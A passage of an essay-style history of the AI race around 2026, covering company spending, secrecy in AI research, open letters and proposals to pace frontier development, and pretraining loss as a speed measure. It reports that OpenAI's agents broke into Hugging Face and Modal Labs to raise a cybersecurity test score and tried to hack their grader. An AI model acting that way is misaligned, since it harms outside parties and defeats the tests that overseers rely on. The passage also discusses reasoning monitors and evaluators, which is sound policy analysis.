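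Shelving the model slowed OpenAI by only weeks. The company kept the same underlying model for future versions and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI also wants developers to be required to document the safety of any advanced run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, before they continue it. These measures clearly take time and money, but the only evidence of how much they slow releases is OpenAI's own account, and confirming it would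 take release dates over a year or more.

Competition has led AI companies to cut some safety work, most clearly the time for outside testing between 2023 and 2025, and to weaken their promises to stop. OpenAI still paused in 2026 after its own agents had caused visible harm, but the pauses were short enough that it risked losing some customers, not its place among the leaders.

### Company money and government money

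In the 1960s it was hard to see who besides ARPA would have paid for AI research on a large scale. Companies now spend far more than any government, as a rough comparison in billions of dollars shows:

| Spender | What the money is for | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Capital spending planned for 2026 | about 200 |
| Alphabet | Capital spending planned for 2026 | 175 to 185 |
| Microsoft | Capital spending in 2026, at the rate of late 2025 | about 150 |
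| Meta | Capital spending planned for 2026 | 115 to 135 |
| US civilian agencies | AI research, request for 2025 | about 3 |
| US Defense Department | Autonomous systems, request for 2026 | about 13 |
| China's national AI fund | Investment over several years | about 8 |

The four companies' plans from early in the year total roughly $650 billion, about forty times the two American government figures combined. Commitments for later years are larger still. Fortune reported that Anthropic alone disclosed about $895 billion of them, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing in November 2026.

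The comparison overstates what the companies spend on research, because capital spending mainly buys buildings and chips, many of which serve customers instead. The Pentagon's figure is also too high, since much of it pays for drones. A fairer comparison counts only what a company spends on computing for research. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on this in 2024, more than all the American civilian agencies together requested for AI research the following year.

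The companies that can spend these sums are able to set the pace. They spend so much partly because they expect profits and can raise capital cheaply. They also fear falling behind, and their leaders say so. In July 2024 Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". Hegseth used nearly the same reasoning about the armed forces.

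### Whether companies or countries set the pace

The timing of product releases suggests that competition between companies, more than rivalry between nations, has set the pace since ChatGPT. Bing's chatbot and Bard appeared within ten weeks of ChatGPT, before any government had a policy on chatbots, and OpenAI's "code red" of 2025 followed a release by Google. The leading American companies are also each other's closest rivals. If rivalry with China were setting the pace, they could use part of their lead over Chinese companies for testing. They mostly have not, because a company that waits three months may lose customers to another American company long before a Chinese one catches up.

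Rivalry between countries matters more for the restraints on the companies. Fear of China has helped them obtain looser rules, and it gives them a better-sounding reason to continue than market share. On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman described AI development as commercial, national and human. They credited commercial competition with driving progress and wrote that countries had a growing stake in having the most capable systems.

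Governments can also slow companies down. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration, which had promised to win the AI race, asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages because of security concerns, with officials approving access customer by customer. The request covered one model from one company. If a government applied it to every leading developer, none could gain customers by releasing first, which would remove the main commercial reason to hurry.

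## How rivalry and fear of misuse closed off AI research

For most of AI's history, researchers published their methods, even when their countries were rivals. Japan's Fifth Generation institute ran a journal in English. Fortune (2015) noted that company laboratories also often shared their work in research papers. By 2026 the leading American companies still published test scores and long safety reports, but they withheld most of what a competitor would need to reproduce their models.

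A company may keep its AI research secret to protect a commercial advantage, to prevent misuse, or to keep its technology from foreign governments. These motives are hard to separate because the same secrecy serves all of them, but the companies and their staff have left a fairly good record of their reasons.

### OpenAI's promise and its early doubts

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it promised to share any patents with the world and to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code (OpenAI, 2015). On an early version of its website, it wrote, "We will not keep information private for private benefit". It expected to keep some technologies private eventually, but only for safety.

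OpenAI's founders privately expected to share less over time. On 2 January 2016, three weeks after the launch, research director Ilya Sutskever sent an email responding to an article about a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves itself very quickly (UPI, 2024). He wrote that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He said it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to its goal, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Elon Musk replied "Yup", according to OpenAI (2024), which released the exchange to defend itself against his lawsuit.

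Sutskever also wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Openness therefore had a commercial use too, since OpenAI was competing with Google for researchers.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it published most of its research but expected to publish less because of "safety and security concerns." It did not mention commercial rivals as a reason. "Security" could include theft by foreign governments, which Musk had worried about the previous summer, but the wording is too vague to be sure. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. To keep that promise, OpenAI would have to know how close other projects were, which becomes harder as they publish less.

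### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. On subjects that appeared often in its training text, it produced a reasonable passage about half the time. OpenAI published a paper about GPT-2 but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code.

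*Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the uses of its model that OpenAI feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. OpenAI admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that delaying the full release would give people time to discuss the dangers. It then released increasingly large versions. According to MIT Technology Review, the first had 8 percent of the full model's parameters and the next about a quarter. Selected partners studied the larger versions before the public got them, and OpenAI released the full model in November.

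The evidence for fear of misuse is strongest in this case, because OpenAI had no product to protect and published a paper on its method, which a company guarding a trade secret would not have done.

*How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that by August, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model, and that it had found no malicious use of the versions it had released. The fear may still have been justified, because OpenAI had not yet released the most capable version. Its partners also found the model's writing very hard to detect, so some misuse may have gone unnoticed. But the reproductions show that withholding a model gains little time when its method is public.

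### The GPT-4 report

Four years later, OpenAI withheld the method too. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, data or training method. OpenAI attributed this to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

Sutskever ranked these reasons in two interviews that week. He told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, that OpenAI was secretive primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". Vincent, in *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, reported that he told The Verge safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change. He did not mention foreign governments in either interview. Commercial advantage was therefore the main motive, and OpenAI was now keeping information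 private for private benefit, which it had once promised not to do.

In a 2016 email, Sutskever set out a plan for OpenAI to share less later. But he explained the shift as if he had changed his mind, saying of OpenAI's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong."

OpenAI may also have had a legal reason to hide its training data, since artists and the photo agency Getty Images were suing other AI companies over copyright. Sutskever said the data was secret because it was part of the technology. He did not reply when Vincent asked whether OpenAI could rule out that the data contained pirated material.

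The safety argument for withholding these details is limited. Knowing how many chips trained GPT-4 helps people build a similar model, but it does not help them write fraudulent emails with GPT-4. In 2023, few besides other large companies could afford to build such a model.

OpenAI did publish one result that was useful to those companies. It had trained small versions of GPT-4, using at most a ten-thousandth of the full model's compute, and fitted their losses to the formula *L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*. Here *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, *C* is the amount of compute, *b* is a negative number, and *c* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. OpenAI used this formula to predict GPT-4's loss accurately. The result showed competitors that spending more on compute still brought predictable gains, but revealed nothing about OpenAI's methods.

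### Google stops sharing

In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared, Jeff Dean told Google's AI researchers to hold off sharing their work with outsiders. The researchers had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. The Washington Post reported in *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up* that Dean said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. ChatGPT did rely on the transformer, an architecture developed at Google.

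In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research and now delayed "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. One researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (quoted in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). DeepMind responded that it remained committed to publishing.

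These accounts point to commercial advantage, and DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, has since confirmed it. In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, he told Albergotti (2026) that there was "so much commercial pressure" that companies could no longer share some things as openly, which he called a shame but understandable.

The policy may have led some researchers to leave DeepMind. An analysis by the data company Zeki found that in spring 2023 DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and engineers for every one who left, but in summer 2026 it hired only about two (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have contributed. The rules are unlikely to be the main cause, because the largest group of those who left went to Anthropic, which keeps its own training methods secret. Former staff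 also mentioned higher pay elsewhere and Google's shift from open-ended research to products.

### Restricted access to Mythos

In 2026 Anthropic began to restrict who could use its best models, as well as withholding how it made them. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic said in its report on the model that it was withholding Mythos from general release because of this large increase in ability. It gave access to a group called Project Glasswing so that its members could fix their software before criminals had a similar tool. The programmer Simon Willison thought the restriction sounded necessary (Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*).

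The members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and more than 40 other organisations, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. This supports Anthropic's explanation, because a company that mainly wanted to keep its model from competitors would be unlikely to give it to Google. The members could use Mythos but not see how it worked, so Anthropic gave up little by sharing it, and its commercial and safety motives did not conflict much in this case.

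In June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the US government collaborated on the restricted release. Separate programs called classifiers check each request to Fable 5. An older, weaker model answers the requests they flag as risky, which happens in fewer than 5 percent of sessions.

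Two of the categories they look for, hacking and dangerous biology or chemistry, concern misuse. The third is distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers and uses them to train a competing model. i-SCOOP reports that Anthropic worried particularly about distillation in authoritarian countries. Fear of foreign copying is more explicit here than in any earlier case, although the same safeguard protects Anthropic from American competitors too. *Behold Mythos!* noted that Anthropic did not disclose the size, design, data or training methods of either model.

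The leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released to anyone outside. Some are still in testing. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it feared the model's own behaviour more than misuse by customers. Companies also have a commercial reason to keep a model in-house, since it can help their research. They rarely explain such decisions, so outsiders mostly have to guess.

### How secrecy affects pace and safety

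Secrecy does not delay competitors for very long, as DeepSeek showed by matching o1. Researchers also take what they know to their next job. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer and co-led work on Google's Gemini models, left Google for OpenAI. Albergotti writes that people at the top laboratories usually told him secrecy made no difference to progress, because staff moved so often that the companies might as well publish.

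Hassabis disagrees and thinks the decline of open research is slowing AI down, and that "it may be a good thing". Both views could be partly right. Researchers who change jobs spread ideas among the few companies that can pay millions for them, but this does little for universities and small firms, which used to learn from papers and sometimes improved on them.

Part of the slowdown comes from duplicated work. Suppose there are 40 ideas to try, and each of four companies has the time and computers to test ten. If they publish their results, they can divide the ideas and test all 40. If they work in secret and choose at random, the chance that all four miss a given idea is 0.75 to the fourth power, or about 32 percent. Together they test about 27 ideas, and each company knows the results of only ten. Real companies tend to favour the same promising ideas, which makes the duplication worse.

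Secrecy can also speed AI up by hiding how far rivals have got. AI systems are hard to count, and Rendall and colleagues add that tests of their abilities are imprecise, so two countries may reach different conclusions about which is stronger. They could even go to war with both expecting to win. A company that can't see its competitor's progress may assume the worst, as Arthur Compton did about the German atomic bomb. (Some mathematical models of AI races suggest that knowing a rival's position can also increase risk-taking.)

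The clearest harm to safety is that outsiders cannot check what companies tell them. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Ben Schmidt of the software company Nomic AI said that people could not tell where GPT-4 would fail without knowing its training data, and that he would not trust a self-driving car trained without snow.

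A company can let people check its work without publishing everything. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI said it planned to give technical details to outside parties who could advise it on what to disclose, and evaluators from METR now work inside the company. Such evaluators can find more than readers of a paper can, but there are few of them, and the company chooses whom to admit. Jess Whittlestone, a British policy researcher, told The Verge that OpenAI had good reasons for withholding details, but that individual companies should not make that decision.

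### Bostrom's argument and the open-weight models

The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered these trade-offs in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), when most companies still published their research. He thought openness was mostly good in the short term because it spread useful technology, but he worried about its effects once advanced AI was close. If every developer has the same code and knows the same methods, none has a lead that would give it time for safety work, and a developer that skips this work may win.

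He therefore judged different kinds of openness separately. The leading American companies now do roughly what his analysis would favour:

| What a developer can share | Bostrom's view of the long-term effect | Usual practice for the best American models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | Probably good | Published in part |
| Goals | Probably good | Published as charters and policies |
| Capabilities | Might make the race closer | Test scores published, mostly for released models |
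| Scientific methods | Could make the race closer | Mostly withheld |
| Source code | Could make the race closer | Withheld, along with the trained model |

However, they arrived at this mostly for commercial reasons. His argument also works only if the leader uses its extra time for safety, which American companies have mostly not done.

Today's dispute is mainly about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In March 2023, weeks after Meta's model LLaMA leaked online, Sutskever predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. People still disagree about this, and OpenAI itself released open-weight models in 2025. The best open-weight models now come from China.

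Opponents of open-weight models argue that a developer cannot take one back after discovering a danger. Users can also remove its safeguards, so if Anthropic published Fable 5, anyone could run it without the classifiers. Supporters reply that more people can study an open model and find its faults, an argument Sutskever conceded had "merit". They also argue that a few companies should not control the technology. Both sides' arguments are sound, and which is stronger depends on what the model can do. The benefits of outside study easily outweigh the danger for a model that writes passable essays, but probably not for one that can find flaws in every major operating system, at least until people have repaired those flaws.

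Chinese releases complicate Bostrom's argument because he mainly worried about a leader giving away its advantage. When DeepSeek, which trailed the leading American companies, published R1 and an account of its methods, those companies could study them while keeping their own work secret. That may have helped the leaders stay ahead, but the release also helped everyone else catch up, including companies that had no frontier model.

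Open-weight models also limit what Anthropic can achieve by restricting Mythos. If the six-to-nine-month gap that US senators cited holds for hacking, a Chinese model could match Mythos Preview between October 2026 and January 2027. If its developer releases the weights, Anthropic's restriction will have given software companies less than a year to fix their products.

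## Attempts to slow AI development, 2023 to 2026

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI launched GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to begin immediately, include all the main developers and be open to outside checks. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. If the companies did not agree quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

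Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the American commission on AI and national security, objected that a pause would simply benefit China. This worry was reasonable for a long pause but exaggerated for one of six months. Nicholson had estimated in 2021 that Chinese AI was a year or two behind, and Chinese companies had been short of advanced chips since October 2022. American companies would probably have lost only part of their lead. A better objection was that the signers could not make Chinese companies join.

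No leading company paused because of the letter. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, so OpenAI may have met the letter's main condition without intending to. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Musk founded xAI the same year. Nobody had an agreed way to tell, before a system was finished, whether it would be more powerful than GPT-4. The signers left this problem unsolved, and it returned in 2026.

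### A letter from inside the companies

The next large appeal came from employees of the leading AI companies, who published "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signers. Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signers by 2 August, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to start his own company. The signers feared the combination of intense competition and AI that increasingly does AI research itself.

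The frontier lab employees asked for much less than the signers of 2023. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that they wanted governments to prepare ways of slowing down, but did not call for anyone to slow down yet. This probably explains why so many signed, since employees could support the request without asking their own company to give anything up.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had also hacked into another company, Modal Labs, and were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later told a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden" against its new abilities. The headline refers to a prisoner's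 dilemma because each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all might prefer that everyone slow down.

### Amodei's plan and Beijing's reply

In mid-September Amodei went further and called for an immediate slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

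His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the program that graded them. They did little damage, but Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. People can check this forecast by September 2027. His warning had better evidence behind it than most in this history, because the agents had actually done these things, whereas the danger of a German bomb or a Soviet missile force was largely inferred.

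Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each leading company takes in outside evaluators, as Anthropic was promising to do on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that they comply.

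Amodei wanted to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of ability, without giving up the American lead, so the plan for slowing down also included demands about chips. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, Anthropic had asked the government to tighten export controls, close the loopholes in them, and stop Chinese companies from training on the answers of American models. Anthropic hoped this would secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, about as long as the delay Amodei wanted. With a smaller lead, the United States could not slow down that much and still be ahead.

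China's commerce ministry dismissed the essay as a bid for American hegemony. The ministry had an obvious interest in attacking chip controls, but the plan gave Beijing little reason to cooperate, because China would have had to accept a permanent disadvantage before negotiating about safety. Anthropic argues, however, that talks with China are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large lead.

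American rivals were more receptive to the call for a slowdown. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed it, so none of them had to slow down alone.

### The White House Accord

Trump adopted the part of the plan that would not slow anyone down. Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that he was still saying in mid-September that AI needed no regulation. On 29 September he presented the voluntary White House Accord, whose six signers promised four layers of oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* lists these as internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by the board.

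The Accord does not limit how fast companies may develop AI. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Vice President JD Vance told the gathering that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Audits can still slow a company if someone has to act on the results. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests, and an outside auditor might have reached the same conclusion. But under the Accord, a company that receives a bad report decides for itself what to do, knowing that competitors may be about to release something. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, which would matter more than a fifth layer.

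### A wait between one model and the next

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the most advanced AI in general. The law would let the government block risky training. Amodei still considered a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a looser promise than the one the company dropped in February.

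The most original element is the speed limit, which would require a company that has trained a much stronger model to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. The wait would give researchers time to find any hidden fault, such as a tendency to deceive users, before the model could pass it on.

A wait of this kind has a useful mathematical property. Suppose the next model needs *W* days of work at the speed the older model makes possible, and the new model would make the same work *s* times faster. Without a wait, the work takes *W*/*s* days. If the company must wait *w* days, it can continue at the old speed in the meantime, so the total becomes *w* + (*W* − *w*)/*s*. The delay is therefore *w*(1 − 1/*s*). With an invented *W* of 300 days, the results are:

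| Speed-up from the new model | Days without a wait | Days with a 14-day wait | Days with a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 150 | 157 | 188 |
| 5 times | 60 | 71 | 120 |
| 10 times | 30 | 43 | 98 |

The rule slows development only a little while AI gives researchers modest help. It slows development much more once AI does most of the research, which is when Amodei most fears losing control. The calculation assumes that the company fully obeys the rule and that people agree on which models are "much stronger".

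Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. The company has also begun working with embedded evaluators. Its wait is a small fraction of what Amodei wants the law to require, and the table suggests that it would hardly slow the company today. Anthropic would lose customers if it waited longer and its competitors did not wait too, so Amodei wants Congress to impose a longer wait on everybody.

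### Who would gain from a slowdown

David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Some people who want much stricter regulation than Sacks does have made the same complaint. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's fears are sincere, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he published the first essay and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf thinks all of the September proposals benefited Anthropic. A law requiring every company to do what Anthropic already does would add costs only for its rivals.

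This criticism applies more to the evaluators and the audits than to the speed limit. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be four to six times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted. It would also hurt the leading company most, because competitors could use the time to catch up. Tighter chip controls would help all the American companies, including Anthropic.

Karpf objects more specifically to the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but the government forces banks to admit supervisors and can fine the banks heavily. Evaluators invited by a company have no such power behind them. They may also hope to work there one day, and Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects independent evaluators either to move into the industry or to be outmatched by it. A law could solve the first problem by giving evaluators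 powers that the company can't take away. Stopping them from changing jobs would be harder, although governments limit such moves in other industries with waiting periods.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has opposed Amodei all year over China and open-source AI. Nvidia wants to sell more chips in China, so Huang's financial interest is as clear as Amodei's.

The plan has so far had little effect in Washington. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals had met with "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Parekh expects the politics to change in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. They would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

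### When rivals agree to compete less

Amodei warned in September that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging". Within a week, on 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. According to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026), the subscribers treated the executives' public support for slowing down as an unlawful agreement between competitors. Customers who pay for the best available AI would get a worse product if the companies agreed to improve it more slowly.

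The suit's obvious weakness is that courts normally require evidence that competitors made an agreement, and several executives praising the same essay is poor evidence of one. An actual agreement to slow down would be easier to challenge. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers whose members had agreed not to bid against each other on price, even though the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The 1984 law that protects joint research would not obviously protect such an agreement, because Congress wrote it for companies that want to do research together, and these companies would be agreeing to do less research.

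Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to let companies discuss safety, but Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, November 2026) reported that most of the antitrust experts who answered a business group's question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would be enough for sharing test methods, but it would give much less protection to companies that agreed on a maximum speed. A law that imposes the same limit on all of them looks like the safest route, because the companies would be obeying the government and would not need an agreement with each other.

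### How to check that a competitor has slowed down

A company that slows down wants to know that others have too. In October 2026 Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

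This is a good reason, and it shows why restraint is hard to verify. Facts that would convince a rival that a company has slowed down would often also help the rival speed up. METR reduced the problem by insisting on the right to report that Anthropic had removed something and to say which conclusions depended on it. Readers still have to trust METR, as they would have to trust an inspector of secret military sites.

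Verifying a slowdown would be harder still between countries. Chips are the most practical thing to inspect, because training the largest models takes many thousands of them in one place or in linked data centres. Inspectors would first have to find them, and an official list could miss many, since estimates of the number smuggled into China vary very widely. Counting chips would also fail to detect better methods, which let a developer train a stronger model on the hardware it already has. Intrusive inspections could detect more of these improvements but might also reveal the methods to the other country.

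### What Trump and Xi put in writing

Trump and Xi Jinping met twice in the autumn of 2026 and discussed AI both times. After the September meeting, the United States announced a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for the two governments to report incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay. Such reports could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but they do not limit what either country builds.

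The November meeting, in Shenzhen, produced less in writing. Trump said the two leaders had agreed that AI needed some "joint guardrails" but did not say what they were. China said the countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was more specific, saying the two sides had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026) found no mention of that agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

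Neither meeting led to a published commitment to develop AI more slowly. Trump's government was also extending its chip controls that month and still spoke of winning the race. Even so, Schmidt's old objection to a pause is weaker because the two leaders discussed the subject at all. The United States and China now have at least the beginning of an official channel for discussing a dangerous AI system, which they lacked in 2023.

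### A limit based on how well models predict

Any speed limit needs a speedometer. On 22 November OpenAI published one that it had used privately, a record of its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token, a short piece of text or computer code. Researchers then test it on material it has not seen. For each token, they look up the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and take −ln *p*. The loss is the average of these numbers:

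*L* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*

A lower loss is better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of about 0.11, and one that always gave it 0.5 would have a loss of about 0.69. Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*, where *L* is the loss, so the second model has a perplexity of 2, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The loss is also called "log-perplexity".

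In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) admitted that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He expected models to gain further transformative abilities once their loss on OpenAI's test reached about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed "common limits", based partly on loss, that companies would promise not to cross until they had met a definite safety goal. One such goal would be to replace today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning and may stop working as models improve.

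Jared Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it doesn't measure what happens after pretraining, when companies use reinforcement learning to teach models to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. A limit on loss alone would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. Companies could also develop better training methods while the limit was in force, then advance rapidly when it was lifted.

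Companies also divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict the same page equally well, with a total loss of 70, the one that splits the page into 100 tokens has a loss per token of 0.70, and the one that splits it into 125 has a loss per token of 0.56. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) warns that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would correct for this. OpenAI used its own private code for testing, but companies would also have to test their models on the same text and keep that text out of everyone's training data.

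With these faults, loss could still work as one measure among several. It would already be an improvement on "more powerful than GPT-4".

### Whether anything has slowed

Progress in pretraining has recently sped up, according to METR. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models released since 2022, estimating the breakpoint from the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times faster. At these rates, OpenAI's models improved more on this measure in the nine months to November than in the three years before. METR notes that the usual relationship between computing power and loss would have suggested a slowdown.

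The exact number is uncertain, ranging from about four to ten depending on how METR fits the lines, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). The test set was small, and OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may have distorted the early part of the curve. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement produced the curve's shape. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but considers it possible.

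OpenAI may also have been catching up. Its pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, and most of its progress in that period came from later stages of training. An anonymous commenter, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company then overcame its problems with larger training runs and applied two years of delayed research all at once. Figures for Anthropic partly support this explanation. Its models' loss had kept falling before 2026, and METR found the recent acceleration less clear at Anthropic than at OpenAI.

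General measures of ability show no matching jump in early 2026. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so test scores can rise while the loss barely moves, or the loss can fall while scores barely move. A sevenfold speedup in loss improvement therefore does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. When METR examined Anthropic, it found a smaller acceleration in benchmark scores, 1.9-fold since October 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause but thought AI was probably responsible for much of the acceleration.

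All of these measures point to faster progress or no change. They support Amodei's first reason for wanting a slowdown, although he dated the acceleration to the summer and the break in OpenAI's loss came in February. But they are weak evidence of whether the appeals of 2026 failed. The acceleration began five months before the employees' letter, and the largest training runs take three or four months, so a model that a company began training after Amodei's September essay would only be finishing around the end of the year. OpenAI did delay one model and shelve another, but it did so because of its own tests and security failures, and lost only weeks. If the calls for restraint have slowed the companies by more than that, the first sign would appear in the models of 2027.

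## What models and experiments say about racing and safety

The case for a compulsory speed limit assumes that a company that slows down alone will lose to its rivals without making anyone much safer. Economists and other researchers have built mathematical models to work out when this is true. They reduce the race to a few quantities, such as the value of winning and the danger of rushing, and calculate what each competitor would do in its own interest. They usually look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own.

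### Racing to the precipice

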